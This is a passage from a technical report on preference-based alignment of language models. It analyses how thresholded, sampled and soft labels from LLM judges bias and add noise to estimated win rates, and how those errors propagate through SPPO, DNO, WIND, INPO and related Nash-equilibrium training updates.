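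Adding opponents does not remove the bias, because it only brings the estimate closer to h. Thresholding does not reliably reduce the variance either. Apart from exact ties, each label is 0 or 1, so the variance with one opponent is h(1 − h). The variance of a sampled verdict has the same form, and thresholding leaves it just as large for a response that beats about half of its opponents. With four opponents, noise of about 0.2 hides C's bias of 0.11 in any one estimate, but averaging over many estimates reduces the noise without reducing the bias.

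Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, analyse this choice of labels as a general statistical problem. They study a setting with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. An auxiliary model estimates the probability that each unlabelled example is a 1, and a final model then learns from labels generated from those probabilities. They compare rounding each probability at one half with drawing a random 0 or 1 that has that probability. (They call the drawn labels "stochastic soft labels", which are sampled hard labels in the present terms.)

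The argument assumes that the auxiliary model is perfect, so only the labelling can cause errors. Labels drawn from the model's probabilities average to the true probability, so the final model is trained towards the right function. Rounded labels average to a different value, and the gap is largest where the true probability is near one half. A simulation with 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled examples showed the same pattern, with rounded labels giving larger errors than drawn ones and the difference growing as the probabilities moved towards one half.

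Xia and Wainwright's result concerns calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They also give the main exception, which is that rounded labels can do as well or slightly better when the goal is only to predict the more likely class. They report a small effect of this kind on real data. Similarly, rounding loses nothing if a method only needs to know which of two responses the majority prefers. But a win rate is an average of probabilities, so those probabilities need to be right.

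### How thresholding moves the equilibrium

If training continues until no policy can beat the current one according to the labels, thresholding changes the final policy. With the true probabilities, the equilibrium of the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Rounding turns the game into rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium gives each response a probability of 1/3. Under the true probabilities, always answering A beats that mixture with probability (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3, or 56.7 percent. The duality gap is therefore 0.133, compared with 0.14 before training, so thresholded labels would barely reduce it here even with unlimited opponents and perfect optimisation.

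The equilibrium shifts because each response's probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the margin, or distance from one half, in the contest between the other two. The margins are 0.2 for B against C, 0.1 for C against A, and 0.3 for A against B, which gives A, B and C weights of 2, 1 and 3. Rounding makes all three margins equal, so the three probabilities become equal too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the same equilibrium to rank AI models. It also computes the equilibrium from pairwise margins, and notes that the result is sensitive to changes in the population whose preferences the margins measure.

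Voting theorists have long known both versions of this equilibrium, which they call a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) uses the margins but notes that several authors keep only their signs, which amounts to thresholding. Someone who believes that a 51 percent majority should count as much as a 99 percent one could defend the equal mixture as the right goal, but it is the wrong goal for a method meant to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

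No such shift occurs when one response beats every other. If A beat C 60 percent of the time instead of losing to it, A would beat both of the others. Always answering A would then win more than half the time against any policy that sometimes gives B or C, whether wins are counted with probabilities or rounded labels. None of those policies could therefore be an equilibrium in either game, so the only equilibrium would be to always answer A.

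Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. They replace each preference probability t with a function Ψ(t) and show that the equilibrium still selects a response that beats all others if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) when t > ½ and below Ψ(½) when t < ½. Rounding and many other distortions meet this condition.

Shi and colleagues also cover the case where no response beats all the others, assuming that no two different responses tie exactly. The Smith set is then the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. With thresholded labels, the equilibrium still mixes several responses, all from the Smith set, though thresholding can change their probabilities. If most prompts have a single response that beats the rest, hard and soft labels lead to the same final equilibrium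 for most prompts.

### Why the size of the majority matters again under a KL penalty

Researchers rarely train for the unrestricted equilibrium. They usually penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before preference training. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty limits how strongly the policy can favour a response, so the strength of the preference matters even when the winner is clear.

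The best policy for a win rate minus this penalty has a simple form, which Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, use in each step of one of their algorithms. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(win rate/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. At a penalised equilibrium, the policy must be the best reply to itself:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y)/β),

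where p(y) is the win rate against π.

With only two responses, A and B, A's win rate minus B's is P(A ≻ B) − ½ under any policy. The penalised equilibrium therefore multiplies the reference odds of A against B by exp((P(A ≻ B) − ½)/β). Suppose the reference policy produces each response half the time and β is 0.1.

| Share of judges who prefer A | Probability of A, soft or sampled labels | Probability of A, thresholded labels |
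|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 95 percent | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Without a penalty, a policy trained on either label type would always answer A. With the penalty, when four judges in ten prefer B, soft labels keep B at 27 percent and thresholded labels reduce it to under 1 percent. A larger β cannot correct this in general, because the thresholded margin is 0.5 for both the 60 percent and the 95 percent majority. β would have to be 5 times larger for the first but only 1.1 times larger for the second. Thresholding can therefore bias any run with a meaningful penalty, even on prompts without cycles. It can also bias a run that stops after a few rounds, since the reference policy still influences the result.

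### Which kind of label a language-model judge gives

The type of label depends on how a run queries the judge. A judge that answers "first" or "second" assigns a probability to each word before it answers. Using those probabilities directly gives a soft label, sampling a word from them gives a sampled hard label, and always taking the more probable word gives a thresholded hard label.

The sampling temperature affects how likely a run is to get each of the two hard labels. If a is the judge's internal score (logit) for "first" minus its score for the other word, the chance of the verdict "first" at temperature T is σ(a/T), where σ is the logistic function. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* to model what they call cooling. Temperature 1 leaves the judge's probability unchanged, temperature 0 rounds it to 0 or 1, and temperatures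 in between move it part of the way there.

The table gives the value that the average label approaches in each setting. The last two columns give the estimated win rates in the three-response example with unlimited opponents.

| How the run obtains the label | Average label when the judge's probability is 0.60 | A's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the probability | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
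| Draws one verdict at temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Draws one verdict at temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Draws one verdict at temperature 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Takes the majority of three verdicts at temperature 1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Takes the verdict at temperature 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Sampling at a low but positive temperature is biased, which is easy to miss because the verdicts still vary. At 0.2, their average settles at the wrong value, and C moves to the wrong side of one half. Majority voting, by people or models, has a similar effect. The average of three votes is an unbiased estimate of the preference probability, but taking the majority partly rounds the estimate, and larger panels bring it closer to the thresholded label. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which grades factual assertions instead of preferences, takes the majority of three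 language-model judges. With GPT-5.4 left out, the other two judges disagreed on 22 percent of cases, so at least that share of the majority verdicts were split two to one.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 40 items, 48 wordings of the judging prompt and both orders of the two responses. Two calls with identical input gave different verdicts about 35 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6 percent of the time at temperature 0. But the verdicts depended more on the prompt's wording at temperature 0, where the variance component for wording was 0.054, up from 0.011 at temperature 1. Rounding can cause this, because a rewording that moves the judge's probability from 0.52 to 0.48 barely affects a soft label but reverses a hard one. A deterministic judge's consistency is therefore poor evidence that its verdicts are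 accurate.

The order of the responses can cause a similar problem. Many judges favour the response shown first, so careful evaluators query the judge in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.75 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. Soft labels average to 0.60, and verdicts sampled at temperature 1 have the same expected average. At temperature 0, the verdicts are 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, so the judge's overall preference for A is recorded as a tie. Feng and colleagues found more ties in Qwen's order-balanced votes at low temperature. Changing only the rule for handling ties shifted their estimate of how lowering the temperature affects accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

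A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges on a Google cloud platform ten times with identical inputs at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5 percent overall, but about 40 percent on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari suspects causes in the computing system, such as rounding errors that depend on which other requests the hardware is processing, but did not isolate them. These flips don't turn thresholded labels into properly sampled ones, because their frequency need not follow the judge's preference probability.

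### Soft labels from judges that reason in writing

Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. This changes what their token probabilities mean, because the reasoning has usually already determined the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the spread of the final probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose the better of two responses from the benchmark RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

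A probability read after GPT-4o's reasoning is thus effectively a hard label. If the run samples the reasoning at random, the probability behaves like a sampled verdict, and averaging over several samples of reasoning recovers a soft label. If the run uses deterministic decoding, always taking the most probable next word, the verdict is fixed but may differ from the judge's majority verdict, because the most probable line of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion from most others. According to *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, models that always reason before answering cannot produce valid output under deterministic decoding. The study runs its reasoning models at temperature 0.6, so their verdicts are sampled labels, though the low temperature may sharpen their distribution.

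Wang and colleagues also compared a judge's most probable verdict with the average of all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. The average picked the human-preferred response more accurately in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, two benchmarks and several prompt formats. The most probable verdict often produced ties and missed slight preferences. On MT-Bench, where several people had judged each pair, they also measured how closely each method matched the share of human votes. When GPT-4o scored each response separately without written reasoning, using the average reduced the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. This is direct evidence that a judge's probabilities carry some information about how divided people are, although the probabilities can still be systematically too confident or too cautious.

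The probabilities are useful only if they are read when the judge is about to give a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked five small open models for a one-character answer and examined the first token. On 12 to 49 percent of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of difficult technical questions, three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict. Software that compares only the two verdict tokens still returns an answer for these pairs. On 924 of them, that answer reversed 90 percent of the time when the responses swapped places, compared with 47 percent when the model could finish writing. In nearly all of the reversals, the model chose whichever response appeared first.

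Accuracy barely changed in most of Villuri and colleagues' tests, so an accuracy check would not reveal the problem. A hard label affected by this problem mostly reflects the order of the responses, and averaging over both orders pulls the estimated win rate towards one half. Villuri and colleagues recommend checking how often a verdict is the judge's most probable first token, which takes one pass through the model per pair and no human labels. This rate varied with the model, the task and even the letters used to label the two responses, so a figure from another study can't replace the check.

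A run can also average soft labels from several judges, a strategy that *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes as common. A plain average treats all judges as equally reliable, so the paper proposes estimating each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves.

Villuri and colleagues report that the leading commercial models do not expose these internal scores. A training run that uses such a model as its judge must therefore use hard labels. If the service allows verdicts to be sampled at temperature 1, the estimate still reflects the judge's probabilities, and the formula for R verdicts on each of M opponents gives its variance. Temperature 0 would give more repeatable verdicts, but their average would be h(y) instead of p(y).

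## How does an error in the estimated win rate affect the policy update?

Training fits the change in a response's log-probability to a target computed from its estimated win rate. Errors that average zero make the target noisier but do not change the best-fitting policy, as long as the target is a linear function of the estimate and the model doesn't memorise individual targets. A systematic error changes that policy even when both conditions hold.

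### Random noise and systematic error in a squared loss

Write f(y) for log(π(y)/π_t(y)), the change in a response's log-probability, and e(y) for the error p̂(y) − p(y). With SPPO's target of η(p̂ − ½), the average loss is

E[(f − η(p̂ − ½))²] = E[(f − η(p − ½))²] − 2η · E[(f − η(p − ½)) · e] + η² · E[e²].

If the errors average zero for every response, the middle term is zero and the last term is η² times the variance of the estimate. The last term does not depend on the new policy, so noise raises every policy's loss by the same amount and does not change which policy minimises it. This holds even if the model cannot represent the exact update. In the three-response example with η = 1, comparing A with one opponent by soft label gives a target of 0, 0.3 or −0.1. These average to the correct 0.07, and the noise adds 0.024 to A's loss.

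*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same property of squared error to argue that one opponent per scored response is enough. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) similarly proves that the gradient of its squared loss is correct on average if the labels are unbiased estimates of the preference probabilities. This condition holds for sampled hard labels but not for thresholded ones.

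Suppose the errors for response y average b(y) instead of zero. The policy that minimises the loss is then the one computed from p(y) + b(y) instead of p(y), and the exact update multiplies the response's probability by an extra factor of exp(η b(y)) before renormalising. A bias shared by all responses cancels in the renormalisation, so only differences in bias matter. Thresholded labels overestimate C's win rate by 0.11 and underestimate A's by 0.02, which makes the odds of C against A too high by a factor of exp(0.13η) after one round. This factor is 1.14 for η = 1 and 3.7 for η = 10.

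### What one gradient step does with a noisy target

The gradient of one response's loss is 2(f(y) − η(p̂(y) − ½)) · ∇log π(y), where ∇log π(y) is the parameter direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. At the start of a round, the policy is still π_t and f(y) is zero, so the first step moves the parameters along ∇log π(y), weighted by the target η(p̂(y) − ½).

Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient method. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of responses in proportion to their reward minus a baseline. In SPPO, the reward is the win rate and the baseline is one half. Standard policy gradient methods sample new responses before every gradient step, while SPPO samples them once per iteration.

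Errors in these weights average out across prompts. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard deviation of 0.025 over a batch of 64 and about 0.0014 over 20,000 prompts. This averaging makes training more accurate about patterns shared across prompts, such as whether judges like short answers. It helps much less with the probability of a single response to a single prompt, which depends mostly on that response's own target.

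Adding the same constant to every target also leaves the average first step unchanged, because the average of ∇log π_t(y) over responses from π_t is zero. Replacing log Z with η/2 can therefore change the noise in the first step but not its average direction, provided the run trains on all sampled responses, not just the best and worst.

### When the model memorises the noise

The squared-loss argument averages over all the noise that could have occurred, but a training run has a fixed dataset. A long response usually has only one target, so no other target offsets its error. A flexible model trained for many epochs (passes through the data) can match every target exactly. Its training loss then reaches zero, but each response's probability is wrong by a factor of about exp(η e(y)). With η = 1, one sampled verdict gives A a target of +0.5 or −0.5. A model that memorises this target multiplies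 A's probability by 1.65 or 0.61 instead of the correct 1.07.

With SPPO's η of 1,000, an error of 0.2 in the win rate shifts the target log-probability by 200, which changes the target probability by a factor of more than 10^86. A response of 400 tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 per token has a log-probability of about −204. Fully fitting an error of +200 could raise that response's probability from almost zero to about 1%.

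Wu and colleagues stop training long before a model could fit such targets. They set a learning-rate schedule for 18 epochs, but start the next iteration from the model at the end of the first epoch, which has about 310 steps with batches of 64. The learning rate rises linearly over the first tenth of the schedule, or 1.8 epochs, so it reaches only a little over half its peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷ by the end of the first epoch. They also use a different third of the prompts in each iteration, which they say is to avoid overfitting.

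Each noisy target therefore contributes to about one small gradient step and acts mostly as a weight on that step. Optimisers for language models also usually rescale gradients by their recent size, which cancels much of the factor η. The setting η = 1,000 is therefore a poor guide to how far the log-probabilities move. A run that used this setting but trained on the same targets for all 18 epochs would risk memorising their noise.

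### Exponentials and logarithms of an estimated win rate

Random noise in p̂ becomes bias when the update formula is not linear in p̂. The exponential function curves upwards, so the average of exp(η p̂) is higher than exp(η p), by a factor of about exp(η² Var[p̂]/2) when the errors are small. For A with one soft-labelled opponent, the average is 1 percent too high at η = 1, 39 percent too high at η = 5, and more than three times the true value at η = 10. Applying the multiplicative-weights formula directly to estimates would therefore favour responses with noisy estimates over equally good responses with precise ones. Regression on the log-probability avoids this because its target is linear in p̂.

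The same exponential appears in the normaliser Z, which is the average of exp(η p(y)) over the policy's responses. Wu and colleagues mention estimating Z from additional responses, but they use the constant η/2 for log Z instead. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates how noisy such an estimate can be with ordinary reward scores in place of win rates. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution and η is 10, a usable estimate requires about 10^40 samples, because rare high scores dominate the average.

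Matrenok and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If the higher score always wins, the quantile is the win rate against the reference policy. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normaliser is exactly (exp(η) − 1)/η. Estimating the quantile still requires sampled responses, but the estimate enters the regression target linearly.

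The same formula can be used to check SPPO's constant, because win rates under a strict order are also spread evenly. At η = 1, log Z is 0.54, close to SPPO's 0.5. At η = 1,000, log Z is about 993, while SPPO uses 500. The exact update would raise the log-probability of only those responses with win rates above 0.993, and by at most 7. SPPO's targets are positive for every response with a win rate above 0.5 and reach 500, which no policy could satisfy because its probabilities would add up to far more than one. The gap between SPPO's constant and log Z has little effect on the first gradient steps, which is another reason to stop SPPO training early.

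Taking the logarithm of p̂ introduces the opposite bias, since the average of log p̂ is lower than log p, by about Var[p̂]/(2p²) when the errors are small. With hard labels, the logarithm is also undefined when a response wins none of its comparisons. A response with a true win rate of 0.2 loses all five of its sampled comparisons with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Adding half a win and half a loss to the count keeps the logarithm of the estimated win rate finite. SPPO's comparison of each response with itself has the same effect. With five verdicts and a true win rate of 0.2, the logarithm then averages −1.59, close to the correct −1.61. But with a true win rate of 0.05, it averages −2.22 instead of −3.00, so the correction makes very poor responses look much better than they are. Soft labels above zero also keep the logarithm finite but leave it biased.

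### How WIND avoids the logarithm

Yang and colleagues study iterative best-of-N training, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate the best of N of its own responses. They prove that this process converges to an equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff is the logarithm of its response's win rate. Because the logarithm is hard to estimate, their method, WIND (short for "win rate dominance"), uses the win rate itself as the payoff. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium that iterative best-of-N reaches also solves WIND's game, and with a small penalty the solutions of the two games are close. These results assume that a reward score decides every comparison, so they do not cover cyclic preferences.

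WIND includes a KL penalty of strength β towards the reference policy. Its exact update is

log π_{t+1}(y) = [log π_t(y) + βη log π_ref(y) + η p(y)] / (1 + βη) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To turn this into a regression, WIND draws two responses y and y' from the current policy for each prompt and replaces p(y) with the single label for y against y'. The squared loss compares the new policy with the resulting target.

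Yang and colleagues also give a cross-entropy loss for 0/1 verdicts. Solving the update for p(y) gives the win rate implied by the new policy's log-probabilities, and the loss trains this implied win rate to predict each verdict. The loss takes the logarithm of the model's prediction, not of the estimated win rate, so it is linear in the verdict and sampled verdicts do not bias it. A third option, a noise-contrastive loss, trains the model by contrasting verdicts with random labels of known frequency.

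For the squared loss, Yang and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds. With n prompts per round, the bound has three parts:

- the starting divergence multiplied by (1/(1 + βη))^T, which shrinks quickly as the rounds continue;
- 2δ_P/β, where δ_P is the judge's largest error on any pair;
- a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

With a perfect judge, the number of sampled responses needed to bring the divergence below ε therefore grows as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. This count accounts for the error from using one random opponent per response. More samples do not reduce the term 2δ_P/β, which comes from the judge's error. For β = 0.1 and a judge that is wrong by at most 0.05, this term equals 1.

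The theorem requires η ≤ β and assumes that the model can represent every exact update and that its outputs stay bounded. The learned and equilibrium policies must not put too much probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Finally, the loss must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which ensures that its gradient is zero only at a global minimum. The constant in front of 1/ε² grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.1, it contains a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million, among other large terms. The theorem therefore supports the rate at which errors shrink, but developers cannot use it to choose the number of samples.

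### What DNO's finite-sample theorem covers

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, trains on pairs of responses. It passes the difference between their win rates through the logistic function σ and fits the policy to the result with a cross-entropy loss. For one round with N training pairs, Rosset and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average squared total variation distance ≤ constant · C_t · R_max² · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

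The total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact multiplicative-weights update is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses, and it is averaged over prompts. |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from. R_max limits how much any response's log-probability can change in the round. C_t is the learned policy's squared error on pairs drawn from the exact and learned policies, divided by its squared error on the training pairs. A smaller C_t means that the training pairs better represent the responses those two policies produce. Rosset and colleagues argue that sampling from the current policy is a good way to keep C_t small. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the exact update.

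The theorem applies to an algorithm that computes the exact win rate, averaged over all opponents, before it fits the policy. The bound therefore covers the error from having only N training pairs, but not the error from sampling opponents.

Noise in the win rates would also add a bias that the theorem omits, because the logistic function is not linear. Suppose the true difference between two win rates is 0.5, and the estimate is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of σ(0) and σ(1) is 0.616, which corresponds to a difference of 0.47, so the bias is small. But Rosset and colleagues also suggest multiplying the win rates by a constant and dividing the step size by it. This leaves the exact update unchanged but pushes the targets towards 0 or 1. With a constant of 10, the same noise gives an average target of 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.11.

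### How errors build up over repeated rounds

Over several rounds, the multiplicative-weights update adds up the estimated win rates:

log π_{T+1}(y) = log π_1(y) + η · (p̂_1(y) + … + p̂_T(y)) + constant.

After T rounds, independent errors with standard deviation s contribute about ηs√T to a response's log-probability, while a fixed bias b contributes ηbT. With s = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the noise is larger for the first 15 rounds, the two are equal at 16, and the bias is 2.5 times as large as the noise after 100. SPPO runs for only three iterations, so errors can cancel little between rounds, and most of the averaging must come from the many prompts within each round.

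A KL penalty with coefficient β limits the build-up of errors because each update pulls the policy back towards the reference, which gradually erases old errors. A fixed bias b would still have a lasting effect. If the win rates stayed constant, it would eventually shift a response's log-probability by b/β, which is 0.5 for b = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) examines when errors cancel in this way in reinforcement learning, for updates with a KL penalty between successive policies. The final error depends on the average of the errors from all rounds. This average tends to zero if each error has mean zero given everything that happened before it, but not in general. Errors in estimated win rates meet this condition if the run draws fresh opponents each round and uses exact or sampled labels. Scores inflated by picking the best of five responses do not meet it.

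*StaQ* (2025) measured how much errors cancel when averaged over rounds in simple reinforcement-learning tasks. Successive rounds reused the same network and much of the same data, so their errors were correlated. The averaged error still fell below the latest round's error as training went on. Language-model training also reuses the network, so partial cancellation seems likely there too, though *StaQ* did not test this.

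### Convergence results with noisy win rates

Nan and colleagues note that most analyses of methods that seek a Nash equilibrium assume the preference probabilities are known and study only how fast the updates reach equilibrium. Wu and colleagues' theorem for SPPO is an example. It sets η in proportion to 1/√T, whereas their experiments set η to 1,000. Rosset and colleagues say only that they expect the errors from each round to add to the existing guarantee.

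For exact multiplicative-weights updates, the standard proof extends easily to noisy win rates. It works for any sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1, including estimates. If each estimate is unbiased given the earlier rounds, then the expected win rate of any response y, chosen in advance, against the average policy over T rounds is at most

½ + log(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

Noise in the estimated win rate does not appear in this bound. A bias of up to b adds at most 2b to the bound, and further rounds do not reduce that amount. The duality gap is measured against the best rival chosen afterwards, which adds a noise term that shrinks as 1/√T. The bound is useful only for small step sizes η, because its η/8 term is 125 at SPPO's setting and a win rate cannot exceed 1.

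Zhou and colleagues prove a result for the final policy instead of the average. Their method, EGPO, takes a trial step in each round, estimates win rates against the trial policy, and then uses them to redo the step from the starting point. Suppose the errors average zero, are independent across responses, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². For a game with KL penalty β and |Y| possible responses, the expected KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is then at most

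(starting divergence) · (1 − ηβ)^T + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β.

The first term vanishes as training continues, but the second remains because of the noise. With M opponents per response, σ² is at most 1/(4M), so the second term is at most log(3|Y|)/(βM). For three possible responses and β = 0.1, this limit is 5.5 with four opponents and 0.22 with 100. If Y instead contains all possible 100-token sequences from Llama 3's vocabulary, the limit is nearly 3,000 with four opponents, which is too large to be informative. The theorem also requires η to be less than 1/(2|Y|), and scoring responses against a shared batch violates the assumption of independent errors.

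Other work on games shows how quickly noisy comparisons can lead to equilibrium. *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm* (2008) covers a broad class of problems that includes finding equilibria, and cites a lower bound on any algorithm's error after t steps. The part of this bound due to noise shrinks only as 1/√t. For two-player games, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves this rate for the current policy, without averaging over rounds, when each player can see the other's action.

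Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, also finds the best possible dependence on the number of actions. The algorithm is a corrected form of multiplicative weights that uses one noisy payoff per round. With d actions per player, its duality gap after t rounds is about √(d/t), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. Preference training fits this setting because it records both responses in every comparison. But d would then be the number of possible responses, and reaching a gap of ε would take about d/ε² comparisons. A language model can learn from far fewer only if what it learns from one response carries over to others, which Zhang's analysis does not cover.

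## Can training use one labelled pair instead of an estimated win rate?

Training can replace the two estimated win rates for a pair of responses with one verdict on which is better, as long as both are independent samples from the current policy. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove that this changes the average training loss only by a constant. Their method, INPO, generates two responses to a prompt and compares them with each other, so it needs no other opponents. A single verdict is a poor estimate of the difference between the two win rates, and it can be wrong on average for a given pair. These errors cancel over many random pairs, so the method depends on how the pairs are chosen.

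### The proof

As before, f(y) is the change in a response's log-probability, log(π(y)/π_t(y)). Subtracting one response's update equation from another's, as in Direct Nash Optimization, leaves

f(y) − f(y') = η(p(y) − p(y')).

A run could therefore draw pairs from π_t and minimise the average of [f(y) − f(y') − η(p(y) − p(y'))]², but it would need both win rates. INPO uses a sampled verdict s instead, which is +1 if the judge prefers y and −1 if the judge prefers y'. It minimises the average of

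[f(y) − f(y') − η s/2]².

Multiplying out each square gives three terms. The first, (f(y) − f(y'))², is the same in both losses, and the last does not depend on the new policy. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant if their middle terms agree, which requires

average of (f(y) − f(y')) · s/2 = average of (f(y) − f(y')) · (p(y) − p(y')).

On the left side, the average of s/2 for a given pair is P(y ≻ y') − ½. Averaging this over y' with y fixed gives p(y) − ½. Averaging it over y with y' fixed gives ½ − p(y'), because y' wins with average probability p(y'). The left side is therefore the average of f(y)(p(y) − ½) plus the average of f(y')(p(y') − ½). These two averages are equal because both responses come from the same policy, so the left side is twice the average of f(y)(p(y) − ½).

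On the right side, the products f(y)p(y) and f(y')p(y') have the same average. The cross terms f(y)p(y') and f(y')p(y) each average to half the mean of f, because the responses are independent and the mean of p is one half. The right side therefore also equals twice the average of f(y)(p(y) − ½), which completes the proof.

The same argument applies to the gradient, since ∇f(y) − ∇f(y') is also a difference of two terms, one for each response. One sampled verdict per pair therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the exact loss's gradient.

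### What a single verdict measures

In the three-response example, the average verdict differs from the win-rate gap for all three pairs of different responses and has the wrong sign for two of them.

| Pair | Share of random pairs | Average of s/2 | Win-rate gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| A and C | 20% | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| B and C | 12% | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
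| Two identical responses | 38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C beats A 60 percent of the time, so verdicts on that pair favour C on average, but the exact update favours A, which has the higher win rate. For each response, these errors average to zero over the responses it is paired with. A is paired with B with probability 0.3 and with C with probability 0.2, so its average error is 0.3 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.18 = 0. INPO recovers the correct update because f assigns one number to each response, and the win rates are the numbers that best fit all the pairs.

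If training draws only one pair per prompt and that pair is A and C, no other pair for that prompt can correct the misleading label. Other prompts with similar responses can correct it only to the extent that the model generalises between them. This matters less if preferences contain no cycles, because the label then usually favours the response with the higher win rate.

### The price in noise

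The mean squared error of s/2 as an estimate of the true win-rate gap is ¼ − 2 Var[p(y)], where the variance is taken over responses from the policy. In the example this is 0.25 − 0.012 = 0.238. With soft labels, P(y ≻ y') − ½ replaces s/2 and the error falls to 0.022. The squared gap averages 0.012, so the error is about 20 times as large as the squared gap with a sampled verdict and less than twice as large with a soft label.

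Pairs of identical responses account for 0.095 of the 0.238, but they contribute nothing to the gradient because f(y) − f(y') is zero for them. The 0.022 that remains with soft labels comes entirely from the cycle. In the variant without a cycle, where A beats C about 90 percent of the time, it would be 0.0006. The choice between soft and sampled labels therefore matters most when preferences are close to a single ranking but judges are divided on individual pairs.

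An alternative is to compare both responses with a third one. Nan and colleagues prove that the difference between the two verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the win-rate gap for each pair, not only on average over random pairs. This requires an extra response and two verdicts instead of one. It also doubles the mean squared error for random pairs, to 0.476 with sampled verdicts and 0.043 with soft labels. The doubling holds for any preferences, so the third response is worthwhile only when a run needs pairs that are not random samples from the current policy.

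SPPO with K = 2 is closely related to INPO. Scoring two random responses against each other with SPPO's formula gives a score difference of P(y ≻ y') − ½, which is INPO's target with a soft label and η = 1.

### INPO with its KL penalty

INPO also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues write η for the inverse of the step size and τ for the strength of the penalty. With η as the step size and β as the penalty, their update is

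log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − βη) log π_t(y) + βη log π_ref(y) + η p(y) + constant.

This is WIND's update with η/(1 + βη) as the step size. To turn it into a loss on pairs, INPO redefines f as

f(y) = log π(y) − (1 − βη) log π_t(y) − βη log π_ref(y).

For each pair, with y_w as the preferred response and y_l as the other, it then minimises

[f(y_w) − f(y_l) − η/2]².

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of both f(y) − f(y') and s, so putting the winner first removes the need for s. The proof still applies because it requires only that f assign one number to each response.

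In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set their η to 0.005 and their τ to a third of that. In this report's notation, the step size η is 200 and β is about 0.0017, so the reference policy has a weight of βη = 1/3 in each update. The regression target is 100 for every pair, however much better the winner is. Fitting it exactly would multiply the odds of the winner against the loser by e^100 in the first iteration, so the target mainly sets the direction of training, as in SPPO.

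Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with exact updates, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds of training. If the step size decreases, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the final policy is at most 32C²/(β²(T + 1)), where C is at least 1. For β = 0.0017 and three rounds, this bound is above two million, which is too loose to be useful for their experiments. They leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

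### What breaks the identity

The first requirement is that both responses come from the policy that the update needs win rates against. If they come from another policy μ, the same proof gives win rates against μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the same dependence on whichever policy generated the pairs for the solution of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), an earlier method with the same kind of squared loss on pairs.

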